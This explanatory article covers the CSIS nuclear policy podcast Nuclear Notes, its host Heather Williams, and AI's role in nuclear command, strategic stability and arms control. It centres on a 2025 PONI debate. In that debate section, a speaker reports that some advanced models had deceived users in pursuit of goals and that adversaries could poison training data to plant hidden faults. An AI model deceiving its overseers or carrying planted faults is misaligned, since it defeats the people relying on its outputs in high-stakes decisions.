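# Nuclear Notes: the CSIS podcast on deterrence, arms control and emerging technology

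## The podcast, its host and its format

Nuclear Notes is a podcast on nuclear weapons policy from the Project on Nuclear Issues (PONI), a programme of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research institute in Washington. PONI's director, Heather Williams, hosts the podcast. Its subjects include deterrence, arms control and how artificial intelligence affects both.

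CSIS's main listings do not confirm that description. In mid-September 2026, the CSIS podcast index did not include Nuclear Notes among its active series, miniseries or past series. On 22 November 2026, the newest items on CSIS's *Heather Williams* page dated from July to November and included events, commentaries and a report, but no podcast episode. The frequency and length of episodes, the guests and the availability of transcripts are therefore unconfirmed. The launch date is also unconfirmed, because several tiles in the index have a photo credit where the series title should be, and a show that started in late November would be too new for either page.

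### PONI and Heather Williams

PONI dates from 2003. Its main purpose is to train and connect people early in their nuclear policy careers, and CSIS's *Project on Nuclear Issues* page calls it a "networked community of next generation professionals". It also publishes research on deterrence, escalation, risk reduction, arms control and disarmament, as well as teaching material for newcomers, such as Deterrence 101, three half-hour videos that explain the core theory through its history and interviews with specialists.

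Much of the programme's work happens in front of an audience. In 2013 PONI held a spring conference, a summer conference at Sandia National Laboratories (one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories) and a live debate on Global Zero, the proposal to eliminate all nuclear weapons. PONI still holds debates. Williams welcomed the audience to one on 24 January 2025 about how far nuclear command systems should rely on AI, and CSIS published the transcript as *PONI Live Debate* (2025).

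Williams came to PONI from academic work on arms control. She was a research fellow on nuclear weapons policy at Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, until January 2015, according to the Belfer Center's *Heather Williams* page. In 2018 and 2019 she advised a House of Lords inquiry into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Until 2022 she was a senior lecturer at King's College London, where she taught arms control, deterrence and disarmament, according to Georgetown University's *Dr. Heather Williams* page. Her doctorate in war studies is also from King's. She held fellowships at MIT and at Harvard's Project on Managing the Atom before joining CSIS.

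According to CSIS, she is also a member of the UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Affairs and a past member of two American advisory bodies, the State Department's International Security Advisory Board and the Defense Science Board. The latter advises the Pentagon, which is responsible for keeping the US nuclear arsenal working.

Her recent writing combines the two concerns. The Trump administration wants denuclearization on the agenda for possible talks with Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Williams (2026), in *Trilateral “Denuclearization”*, argues that Washington should use such talks to promote transparency and lay the groundwork for arms control among the three powers, and that it should also "out-compete Beijing and Moscow in nuclear diplomacy". On this view, a government can negotiate limits with its rivals while competing with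 them, without waiting for relations to improve.

### Other series with a similar name or voice

The name Nuclear Notes is older than the podcast. PONI used it in the 2010s for a written publication, and CSIS's older *Project on Nuclear Issues* listing dates one issue, edited by Sarah Weiner, to 4 September 2013. CSIS's *Nuclear Notes* page for the first issue of the fourth volume describes a forum where "rising experts", meaning graduate students and early-career professionals, could publish independent research or ideas from their work as analysts and implementers of nuclear policy. The page does not mention an audio series, and the shared title is weak evidence that the podcast grew out of the publication.

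CSIS's audio briefs are easier to mistake for the podcast, because the website labels them "Podcast Episode by Heather Williams". Williams writes a commentary, and text-to-speech software from ElevenLabs turns it into a recording, with no conversation or guest. The notes to *Can the United States Immediately Return to Nuclear Testing?* and *Why Russia Keeps Rattling the Nuclear Saber* both describe this process. The audio version of the first appeared on 30 October 2025, the same day as the written piece. Because of the label, a search of the CSIS site for podcast episodes by Williams will turn up articles that she never recorded.

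Williams speaks in HTK, a discussion series, alongside her CSIS colleagues Tom Karako and Kari Bingen. CSIS lists the sessions as events. They cover more than nuclear policy. The four on Williams's page between July and November 2026 were about NATO's strategic forces, space launch, the war in Iran and the American nuclear-armed cruise missile for ships and submarines.

PONI has made at least one other podcast, the *PONI Pathbreakers Podcast Series*, with Smart Women, Smart Power, another CSIS initiative. Its five episodes, hosted by Beverly Kirk, featured women at the forefront of the nuclear field. The first episode covered cyber deterrence and nuclear security, and later ones covered Congress, careers in the weapons laboratories and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Williams, then still at King's, was a guest on the fourth episode and discussed the future of arms control treaties with Rose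 Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO. A separate CSIS programme on proliferation made *Tracking Nuclear Weapons Programs*, whose episodes from April and June 2017 covered secrecy and transparency.

Williams has also been a guest outside CSIS, on Panda's podcast at the magazine War on the Rocks. In the episode *The Risk of Russian Nuclear Use*, Panda (2024) interviewed her about a study she co-authored on the risk of nuclear use in the war in Ukraine.

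The table sets out dated items of these kinds from 2024 to 2026. None of them carries the name Nuclear Notes.

| Date | Title | Kind of item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2024 | The Risk of Russian Nuclear Use | Interview on Ankit Panda's podcast |
| 24 January 2025 | PONI Live Debate: AI Integration in NC3 | Public debate, with video and transcript |
| 14 October 2025 | Pitting Nuclear Modernization Against Powering AI | Listed as a podcast episode; written version of the same date |
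| 30 October 2025 | Can the United States Immediately Return to Nuclear Testing? | Audio brief, read by software |
| 21 July 2026 | NATO Summit and European Strategic Forces Priorities | HTK event |
| 9 September 2026 | Space Launch Capacity and Contenders | HTK event |
| 14 October 2026 | The Iran War: How Does This End? | HTK event |
| 4 November 2026 | The Return of the Nuclear Sea-Launched Cruise Missile | HTK event |

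### The basic concepts

*Deterrence* means preventing an attack by convincing the adversary that it would lose more than it would gain. Between nuclear powers, the threat is usually retaliation, which works only if the attacked side would still have weapons left to use. *Second-strike capability* is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, says that nuclear deterrence depends on this capability and that some theorists expect advanced AI to remove it.

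Nuclear war could start in several ways despite deterrence. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, a presentation from September 2026, the Harvard nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn (2026) grants that deterrence makes a rational decision to start a nuclear war hard to imagine. He then points to the crises of the Cold War, when the danger came from accidents, unauthorized use, miscalculation under pressure and decisions based on wrong information. John F. Kennedy guessed that the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 was one in three. Small risks also matter if they persist. If the chance of nuclear war is one in a thousand every year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or a little under 10 per cent.

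A leader might also choose to strike first. Bunn sorts the possible motives by what the leader believes:

- an attack is already on its way (preemptive)
- the adversary is about to acquire a dangerous capability (preventive)
- the survival of the state or another vital interest depends on nuclear use (defensive)
- nuclear use will secure an important victory (offensive)
- nuclear use will force the adversary to do something (coercive)
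- the country's own weapons will be lost unless it uses them (force protective)

The preemptive and force-protective motives can strengthen each other. If one side's missiles are vulnerable, its leader has a reason to launch them early in a crisis. The other side knows this and has a reason to attack first, even if neither wanted a war when the crisis began. *Strategic stability* is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for more weapons. Weapons that can survive an attack help to create this stability, because a leader who is sure of being able to retaliate later does not need to launch early.

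On the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026), Harold Trinkunas of Stanford University argued that assumptions about deterrence from the US–Soviet relationship no longer hold now that there are more nuclear-armed states and wider access to AI, cyber weapons and hypersonic missiles. A force that is safe from one rival may not be safe from two, and expanding it to deter one may alarm the other.

*Arms control* means agreed limits on weapons or their use, with or without means of checking compliance. It can support stability by capping the forces each side fears, and information exchanged under an agreement gives governments less reason to plan for the worst. Its aim is narrower than disarmament, since states may limit arsenals they intend to keep. The last nuclear arms control treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026, and Williams proposed three-way talks nine months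 later. Bunn argues that avoiding a crisis is mainly a matter of foreign policy. In his view, stopping a crisis from becoming a conflict takes deterrence, negotiation and reassurance, and the emphasis on deterrence grows once the conflict has begun.

All of this assumes that leaders can find out what is happening and get their orders through. *NC3* (nuclear command, control and communications) is the people, procedures and systems that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to nuclear forces. Specialists often call it the "fourth leg" of the American nuclear enterprise, as the Institute for Security and Technology notes in its *Q&A* (2025); the other three are land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Missiles and submarines that survive an attack can't be used to retaliate if no valid order reaches them. A false warning could also persuade a leader that an attack is on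 its way, which is the preemptive case on Bunn's list.

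## Episodes on AI in nuclear command and control

No Nuclear Notes episode on AI in nuclear command and control has been confirmed, so this section instead covers a live PONI debate that Williams chaired on 24 January 2025.

### The chain from warning to launch

Several steps lie between the first sign of an attack and a nuclear response. Satellites and radars detect what may be a launch. Officers use software to help assess whether the warning is real and where the missiles are heading. Advisers present options to the president, who decides and gives the order. Communications systems then carry the order to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers.

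Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out that leaders may have only minutes under launch on warning, a policy of firing before the incoming missiles land, but may have days or weeks in other crises.

Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, also distinguishes the authority in this chain from the equipment. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear forces. Its five functions are managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces to carry them out. NC3 is the means of performing these functions. A machine with no authority to launch weapons can still change what the president knows and how long the president has to think.

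The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many conventional sensors and intelligence networks feed into them. One part of the system, the "thin line", has to keep working through a first strike and the response to it. The whole system must also meet the "always/never" requirement, which means that nuclear weapons must always be available to the president and must never be used by accident or without authority.

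### The PONI debate of 24 January 2025

The motion was that the United States should rely more on AI "to enhance decision-making in its NC3 systems". Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who founded the firm Tanagra Enterprises, spoke for it. Paul Scharre, director of studies at the Center for a New American Security and author of *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, spoke against it. Each had eight minutes to open and four to reply. They took questions first from Chris Andrews of the National Defense University and then from the audience, which had a little over a hundred people in the room. CSIS's transcript contains no audience vote.

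Mineiro argued that AI suits almost all of NC3, except for automated authority to release nuclear weapons with no human "on the loop". A human on the loop usually supervises a machine and can step in, while a human *in the loop* makes the decision. Taken literally, her position would allow automated release under human supervision. She ruled that out in her rebuttal, saying that the use of nuclear weapons is a human judgment that AI cannot replace.

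She began by saying that AI is already in the system. Engineers use it to design computer chips, and missile-warning systems use it to process images and signals. She relied on a broad definition from US law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by humans. Yet Shanahan wrote eight months later that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. The two probably meant different things by "AI". If so, Mineiro's point is weaker than it seems, because knowing that a radar uses AI to process signals doesn't help much in deciding whether a language model should help to brief the president.

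She also argued that AI could give the president more time to consider a response. An intercontinental missile takes about 25 to 30 minutes to arrive, and faster software would use less of that time to sort the data and work out flight paths. She said AI can also help planners run war games and exercises, and model how the United States would use its forces. The agency that maintains American warheads already invests heavily in supercomputers to model the effects of nuclear weapons.

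Scharre questioned AI's reliability. He argued that AI does badly in situations unlike its training data, and that there is no training data for nuclear war. A system could therefore work well in peacetime, win its operators' trust and then fail in a crisis. Adversaries could also corrupt the training data and plant faults that tests do not reveal. Some advanced models had deceived their users in pursuit of a goal, and developers did not know how to stop this reliably. He also did not trust the military to manage such a technology without mistakes. In 2007 the Air Force left six nuclear missiles unattended for 36 hours and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana without anyone noticing they were missing.

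Some of this depends on the state of AI in January 2025, and models have improved greatly since. The lack of data is a more lasting problem. Michael Horowitz stressed on Horns of a Dilemma in 2026 how much data matters for nuclear applications that rely on simulations. Better models can learn more from a simulation, but they can't show that its designers guessed correctly how a real nuclear crisis would unfold.

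The rebuttals narrowed the dispute. Scharre accepted AI in chip design and aircraft autopilots, where the task is the same in peace and war and engineers can test the result. He objected to using it in decisions about nuclear weapons, or to supply those decisions with information that might look different in a crisis. He said that being right 80 or 90 per cent of the time is enough in many fields but does not meet the always/never requirement. Mineiro conceded that biased training data was a danger and ruled out what she called "co-generation", in which AI would help draft the nuclear response.

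Andrews suggested that the accidents Scharre had cited could be an argument for automation. If people have such a poor record with nuclear weapons, automated checks might make the weapons safer. Scharre agreed about simple checks, but compared more complex systems with self-driving cars. About 30,000 people die on American roads each year, so human drivers set a low standard, and self-driving cars learn on the same roads where they will later operate. Even so, they have had accidents while learning. Nuclear command offers no similar practice under real conditions, and in his view it cannot tolerate such accidents.

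Andrews then asked Mineiro how adversaries would react to more AI in American NC3. She granted that there was room for "real consternation" and noted that Russia and China have also invested heavily in AI. She did not explain how Washington could reassure them.

An audience member asked who would be accountable if AI failed, and Mineiro answered that it would be the person who made the decision. Williams asked whether anyone would always know who that was. Mineiro said yes, for the order itself. Williams then asked whether you would always be able to trace who was responsible if AI had contributed to the information behind the order and something went wrong. "No. You would not," Mineiro replied. Her answer shows a weakness in relying on a human decision-maker for accountability, because the president can be fully responsible for an order and still have no way of knowing who or what produced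 a mistaken warning.

Another questioner asked Scharre whether explainable AI, which aims to show why a system produced a given output, would change his mind. He said it would be a "gamechanger" if it truly worked, but it was a long way off. When ordinary software fails, engineers can read the code and find the cause, whereas a neural network's output results from a vast number of connections. A language model can give a reason for its answer, but that may not be the real reason.

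The speakers agreed more by the end than at the start, as Williams remarked. The table compares their positions with Shanahan's at each link of the chain.

| Link | Mineiro | Scharre | Shanahan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Yes; AI already processes their data | Yes, for recognizing known objects such as a mobile missile launcher | Possible gains in early warning, but tracking a rival's nuclear forces could be destabilizing |
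| Assessment of a warning | Yes, to classify objects and calculate flight paths | No to AI that predicts a surprise attack | Language models are too brittle and opaque for this kind of intelligence analysis |
| Options for the president | Yes to planning and war games in advance; no to drafting the response | An algorithm's recommendation could add confusion | Officials should disclose any use of generative AI |
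| The order | Human decision | Human decision | Human decision |
| Transmission | Yes in principle, but no automated release | No separate view | No automated execution of a launch |

The main disagreement is about the second link, assessing a warning. Mineiro sees this as data processing, which machines do well. Scharre thinks it depends on context, and he gave the example of a Soviet officer who had to judge an alarm for himself.

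### How far to trust an alarm

In 1983 Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when he received an alert that five American missiles were on their way. He thought a surprise attack would involve far more than five, and he knew the Soviet warning satellites were new and might not work properly, so he reported a malfunction. Scharre argued that an AI system in Petrov's place would have done whatever its training led it to do.

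A calculation shows why doubt can be reasonable even when the detector is good. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. A detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of quiet days. Over a billion days there would be 1,000 attacks, and the detector would catch 990 of them. It would also raise 999,999 false alarms. The chance that an alarm means a real attack is therefore:

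990 ÷ (990 + 999,999) ≈ 0.001, or about 0.1 per cent.

Real attacks are so rare in this example that false alarms far outnumber them. Catching every attack instead of 99 per cent would barely change the figure. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its level would help more, but would still raise the figure only to about 1 per cent.

A second detector makes a much larger difference if it is independent of the first. With the same error rates, both would raise a false alarm on only one quiet day in a million. If both raise the alarm, the chance of a real attack is about 50 per cent, and if a third independent detector does too, it is about 99.9 per cent. But if a shared fault made the second detector repeat one in ten of the first one's false alarms, two alarms would mean a real attack only about 1 per cent of the time. This matters for AI because two systems trained on the same simulated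 attacks may make the same mistakes.

Political context changes how likely an attack is before any alarm sounds. If a severe crisis raises the chance of an attack that day to one in a thousand, a single alarm from the original detector would be real about half the time. The details of the alarm also matter. Suppose only 1 per cent of real attacks would begin with five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show five. Even in the crisis, an alarm showing five missiles would then be real only about 2 per cent of the time. Petrov reasoned in much this way, though he did not calculate probabilities.

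Software could do this arithmetic faster than an officer, but the hard part is choosing the inputs. There is no record of past nuclear attacks from which to estimate how likely one is today or how many missiles it would involve, so someone has to make those judgments before or during a crisis.

### Automation bias and the argument about time

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It weakens the human-in-the-loop rule, because a person can have the final say and still approve whatever the machine recommends. Scharre's example was the Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Its human operators were nominally in control but did not understand how the highly automated system was behaving. He also doubted that people can take over at the last moment, as when a driver has a split second to correct a self-driving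 car at 70 miles an hour.

An audience member asked Mineiro how to counter automation bias when decisions are urgent and the facts uncertain. She said she had no easy answer and that the problem needed more funding and study. More broadly, she said AI could give leaders better information and more time. The political psychologist Rose McDermott argued on Horns of a Dilemma in April 2026 that systematic biases in human judgment can also undermine nuclear deterrence.

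Scharre welcomed anything that would buy time, but questioned whether AI would do so if leaders were unsure whether to believe it. Suppose officers need ten minutes to assess a warning and software cuts this to four. The president gains six minutes if the officers accept the result at once, but only one if they spend five minutes checking it. However, automation bias does the most harm when officers skip the check.

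Military commanders may also use the saved time to act sooner. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate decision-making" while remaining subordinate to human authority. Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning and warhead safety, but he expects the risks to outweigh the benefits if AI greatly shortens the time for nuclear decisions or reduces human involvement in them.

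He worries more about AI outside NC3. An error in one model could spread through connected systems, and leaders might not know that AI had shaped an intelligence assessment. An analyst could use a language model for a routine task whose results later reach nuclear planners. Adversaries could fake a recording of a leader's statement during a crisis. AI agents, which act across networks with little supervision, would be even harder to predict. Shanahan wants officials to map these indirect routes and test them in exercises, but warns that no current simulation can capture the whole system in a real crisis.

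A year later, he emphasized this concern more. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) told an audience in Washington that the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true", from faster decisions and from AI that acts on people's behalf. A ban on automated launch would not address any of these risks.

### The Biden–Xi statement and the position in 2026

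In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre called this a "huge diplomatic win". He also praised the commitment in the Nuclear Posture Review, the US government's statement of nuclear policy, to keep a human in the loop. The agreement with Xi is not binding. It also covers only the decision, so a government could honour it and still let AI assess the warning that the decision depends on.

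Some governments have used broader language. In a 2022 United Nations working paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" could cover assessing a warning, though Shanahan notes that the paper does not mention AI. An early draft of the US-led declaration on responsible military AI contained similar wording, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

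At the close of the debate, Williams told the audience that Russia had been reluctant to sign a human-in-the-loop statement. She suggested raising the subject in any new arms control talks between the United States and Russia. Scharre wanted governments to work out what human control means in practice, including the limits on how their own forces may use AI.

In September 2026, Shanahan hoped that a coming meeting between Donald Trump and Xi would begin to turn the principle into concrete measures. The following month, Williams (2026) wrote in *Disarmament by Replacement* that the nuclear order lacks tools for dealing with emerging technologies, especially AI. That spring, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had failed to reach consensus for the third review conference in a row. By 20 November, the leaders of the United States, Russia and China had held their first formal three-way summit,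 according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nukes of Hazard podcast* (2026) page. It is unconfirmed whether they discussed human control of nuclear weapons, and each government's current position on AI in NC3 is also unconfirmed.

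## Episodes on AI and strategic stability

CSIS's listings show no Nuclear Notes episode on AI and strategic stability, but Williams has written on related subjects, and other researchers have discussed this one on other podcasts. For example, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace recorded an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025. Rodriguez introduced it with the theory that AI could end nuclear deterrence, for instance by disabling a rival's command networks or improving missile defences. In this theory, the first country with such capabilities could then have unprecedented power to coerce the others.

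Lalwani and Winter-Levy also argue, independently of this theory, that even if deterrence survives, AI could spur arms races, encourage riskier nuclear postures and leave leaders dangerously little time to respond. This is easier to believe, because ending deterrence would take an attack that worked almost perfectly, whereas a government may build more weapons, or plan to fire them sooner, if it merely suspects that such an attack is becoming possible.

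### Finding missiles and submarines

Nuclear states protect part of their arsenals by moving missiles around on trucks and submarines. AI could help an attacker find these weapons by searching satellite images, radar data and sonar recordings much faster than human analysts can. A government that feared its weapons could now be found would have reasons to fire them early in a crisis, let local commanders launch them, or build more.

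An attacker who finds a mobile launcher may still miss it, because it can move before the missile arrives. A launcher truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 17 kilometres in the 25 minutes an intercontinental missile takes to reach its target. If the truck can drive in any direction, it could be anywhere in an area of roughly 870 square kilometres by then. A weapon that arrived in five minutes would cut this to about 35 square kilometres. Without such a fast weapon, the attacker has to keep track of the truck and redirect the missile in flight.

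The attacker also has to destroy nearly every launcher. The table assumes that each launcher is equally likely to be destroyed and that the attempts are independent.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 10 | Chance that none of 10 survives | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 35% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% | 1 | 37% |
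| 99.9% | 0.01 | 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Better searching therefore threatens small arsenals first, and their owners can respond by adding launchers. But real failures would not be independent, since a decoy that fooled the recognition software could save dozens of launchers at once. Nobody can rehearse the whole strike against a real enemy, so the attacker would not know which row of the table applied.

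A leader might attack even without expecting to destroy all of a rival's weapons. In one of Bunn's cases, the rival's forces are so vulnerable that a leader believes a "damage-limiting" strike, meant to reduce the retaliation, is possible. In peacetime, the prospect of ten surviving missiles should deter almost anyone, but a leader convinced that war is coming anyway may prefer facing ten missiles to facing a hundred.

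Submarines are harder to find than missile trucks because seawater blocks most radio waves and light, so searchers depend largely on sound. AI can pick out a faint signal from background noise, but only if a sensor was close enough to record it. Missing one submarine is worse for the attacker than missing one truck, because one submarine can carry dozens of warheads.

The side that is hiding can also use AI to study its own forces as an enemy would see them, vary predictable patrol routes and design better decoys. It can also change its habits after the enemy has trained its software on the old ones. It is therefore unclear which side gains more from better AI overall, and the answer may differ between a large country with many roads and a small one with few places to hide.

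China has an estimated 600 nuclear warheads and may have 1,000 by 2030, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026). Writing in September 2025, Williams and her colleague Joseph Rodgers interpreted a Beijing parade of land-, sea- and air-launched missiles as a signal meant to deter intervention in a war over Taiwan. A larger and more varied force would also be harder to destroy in a first strike. If Beijing is expanding partly for that reason, better American search technology gives it more reason to continue, and Washington may then want more weapons to cover the new targets.

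The most dramatic forecasts deserve some skepticism. In an April 2026 interview on Horns of a Dilemma, Cameron Tracy argued that predictions about warfare often give too much weight to extreme scenarios, and that professional and organizational incentives reinforce the habit. He drew on the war in Ukraine, which provides little direct evidence about hunting for submarines. But governments also plan around extreme scenarios, so an exaggerated forecast can still start an arms race.

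### Missile defence after a first strike

Missile defences are most useful to a country that has already struck first. Suppose a state has 200 warheads and an attacker destroys 190 of them on the ground. If the attacker's defences have an 80 per cent chance of stopping each of the remaining ten, two get through on average, and the chance of stopping all ten is about 11 per cent. If AI raised the interception rate to 95 per cent, that chance would rise to about 60 per cent.

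If the state had fired all 200 warheads before the attack landed, the same defences would have let through 40 at the lower interception rate and ten at the higher one. This gives it a reason to launch early. It could also build more warheads, and may do so even if the other side wants defences only for protection, because the other side's intentions can change faster than the state can expand its arsenal.

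AI could help defenders tell warheads from decoys and decide which interceptor to fire at which target, but it can't make up for a shortage of interceptors. A country with 50 interceptors that fires two at each warhead can engage only 25 warheads, however good its software. That makes it cheaper for a rival to overwhelm the system. The assumption above that the defenders could engage all 200 warheads therefore favors the defenders.

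The effect on stability also depends on what the defences protect. Interceptors around missile bases and command centres can help more of a second-strike force survive an attack. Those around cities protect the population from the retaliation that the other side relies on for deterrence.

### Cyberattacks and shorter decision times

An attacker could also attack the systems that control the missiles instead of the missiles themselves. AI that finds software flaws quickly could help a state disrupt a rival's warning sensors or the links that carry launch orders. A government that feared losing contact with its forces might give commanders authority to launch on their own, or decide to launch before its communications failed. Either would make an unauthorized or mistaken launch more likely.

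The fear could arise without any such attack. Hackers often use the same methods to copy information from a network as to disable it, and a government that discovered an intrusion during a crisis might have no time to find out the intruder's purpose. Many sensors and networks also serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so an operation meant to help win a conventional battle could look like the start of a nuclear attack.

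Bunn asks whether conventional strikes in response to a devastating cyberattack would make escalation more likely. He considers deterrence across land, air, sea, space and cyberspace "still poorly understood". Defenders can use AI to find and repair the flaws that attackers would exploit, which could make command systems safer than they are now. But having to test every change to a nuclear system may slow the repairs, and attackers face no such delay.

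Time pressure is common to these dangers. Harold Trinkunas, in his March 2026 interview on Horns of a Dilemma, warned of pre-emption and of unintended escalation driven by automation. He also suggested that new technologies could produce effects once associated only with nuclear weapons. Leaders might then have to decide whether to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a non-nuclear attack.

In her Horns of a Dilemma interview, Rose McDermott used Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slower thinking. Shorter deadlines leave less time for slower thinking. Each government may speed up its preparations to avoid being caught unprepared, but this also gives its rival less time to respond. If both do this, neither gains an advantage and both have less time to find a mistake.

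### Automation and the credibility of threats

These mechanisms could all push a frightened government towards automation. A government might also choose it deliberately, to make its threats more believable. *Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI* (Schwartz, Horowitz and Panda, 2026), an episode of Panda's podcast, discusses an article by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz on this possibility. Horowitz, who directs Perry World House, a global policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, discussed a separate article he wrote on AI and strategic stability in the Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026).

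The argument begins with an old problem in deterrence. A leader who threatens nuclear retaliation may not want to carry it out, because doing so could lead to the destruction of the leader's own country. An adversary who knows this may doubt the threat. Automating the launch removes the leader's chance to back down.

An invented example shows why this could work. Seizing a piece of territory is worth 10 to an aggressor, and suffering nuclear retaliation is worth −1,000, so the aggressor gains on average as long as the chance of retaliation is below 1 per cent. It would attack if it thought a human leader had a 0.5 per cent chance of retaliating, but not if it thought an automated system had a 50 per cent chance of doing so.

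The defender also has to account for accidents. Suppose an opportunity for such an attack arises once in 100 years and the territory is worth 10 to the defender, so the average loss is 0.1 a year. If the automated system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of starting a nuclear war by mistake, and the war would mean a loss of 1,000, the average loss is 1 a year. Automation prevents the attack in this example but makes the defender's average loss ten times larger. It breaks even only if the annual chance of an accident falls to one in 10,000. Confirming a rate that low by observation, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 30,000 years without an accident.

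The threat also works only if the adversary knows about the system and believes nobody can switch it off. Most adversaries would suspect there is an off switch, because most leaders would want one. A demonstration that removed this doubt would also show the adversary what to sabotage.

A human threat can be credible enough without automation when a leader cares strongly about the outcome. According to Bunn, US agencies estimated a 50 per cent chance that Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's 2022 counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Automation would add most to threats over smaller stakes, where a nuclear war would be hardest to justify. Aggressors could use it as well as defenders, for example to deter anyone from retaking territory they had just seized.

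### Williams on plutonium for AI data centres

AI's demand for electricity can affect nuclear arsenals even if no military uses AI. Plutonium forms the core of a nuclear warhead, known as a pit. The Trump administration plans to move plutonium from the national stockpile to civilian nuclear energy projects, some of which would power AI data centres. *Pitting Nuclear Modernization Against Powering AI*, a written commentary by Williams that CSIS published on 14 October 2025, considers how this would affect national security and the replacement of ageing American nuclear weapons.

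How far the two aims conflict depends on which plutonium the government gives up. Giving up material it will never need for warheads would not weaken the arsenal, although preparing it as reactor fuel may still occupy specialists and secure facilities that the weapons programme could use. Giving up material from the reserve would make it harder for a later president to expand the arsenal. That might reassure rivals, but only if inspectors could confirm that the plutonium had gone into reactors, not weapons. Civilian companies would also have to guard material that a thief could use to make a bomb.

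### Arms control after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged data, notified each other of changes and could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The limits lasted until the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, but most of the means of checking them had already ended.

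Three days earlier, CSIS published Williams's *Three Truths About the End of New START and What It Means for Strategic Competition*. She argued that the end of the treaty would not necessarily lead to an arms race or a massive American build-up, and that it could be an opportunity for a "new era of arms control". Trump used the same phrase after declining Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year. According to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026), the United States and Russia could now increase their deployed strategic weapons for the first time in more than 35 years.

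The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, is more pessimistic. It warns of a three-way arms race and says the United States has approved almost $1 trillion in spending on nuclear modernization, with plans for nearly $2 trillion. It expects those plans to take the number and size of American warheads far beyond any adversary's. Williams wrote only that the treaty's end need not lead to a massive build-up, but if the institute is right about these plans, Washington is already preparing one. Her hope for new agreements also depends on China. Experts at an online briefing in March saw little chance of bringing China into an agreement soon, according to The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* (2026). Thomas Countryman, who chairs the Arms Control Association's board, said there was "no shortage of good ideas".

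A treaty between the United States, Russia and China is difficult partly because of warhead numbers. If the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wants as many as the United States, no treaty can satisfy both unless China has none. Equal limits at the New START level would let China expand well beyond its present force, while limits at each country's current level would keep China permanently behind.

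AI could make arms limits easier to check. Software that finds mobile launchers in satellite images can also count them, and inspectors could compare the count with what a government has declared. But the same software could help an attacker target the launchers. Delaying the checks would partly solve this problem, because a month-old count is good enough for an inspector but of little use to an attacker. A treaty could therefore require governments to declare totals and accept delayed checks without revealing where each launcher is today.

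### Talks among the three powers

This tension is directly relevant to the transparency that Williams recommended in November 2026, before Trump, Xi and Putin met. A brief in Pacific Forum's *The Pilot* explains why Beijing might refuse. As long as China has the weaker force, openness could give Washington the information it needs to constrain China, so Beijing may see transparency as a concession with little in return. Better search technology strengthens this objection because a smaller force depends more on secrecy.

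The same brief criticizes the American policy of talking to willing partners while expanding US forces if others refuse, arguing that it may be a coherent way to compete but is not a viable path to stability. Williams also wants to combine competition with negotiation, but she calls for diplomatic competition. The American policy could work if the prospect of a larger US arsenal makes Beijing more willing to accept limits, but it could fail if Beijing builds faster instead, which the mechanisms above give it several reasons to do.

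Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 (Council on Foreign Relations, *Six Experts on the Significance of Trump, Xi, and Putin’s First Trilateral*, 2026). Before the meeting, Zhang's *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen* (2026) had presented it as a chance to start a three-way arms control agreement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) described a more modest goal. It argued that progress needs sustained talks among diplomatic, political and military experts, and that clear instructions from the leaders to begin them would be a significant outcome.

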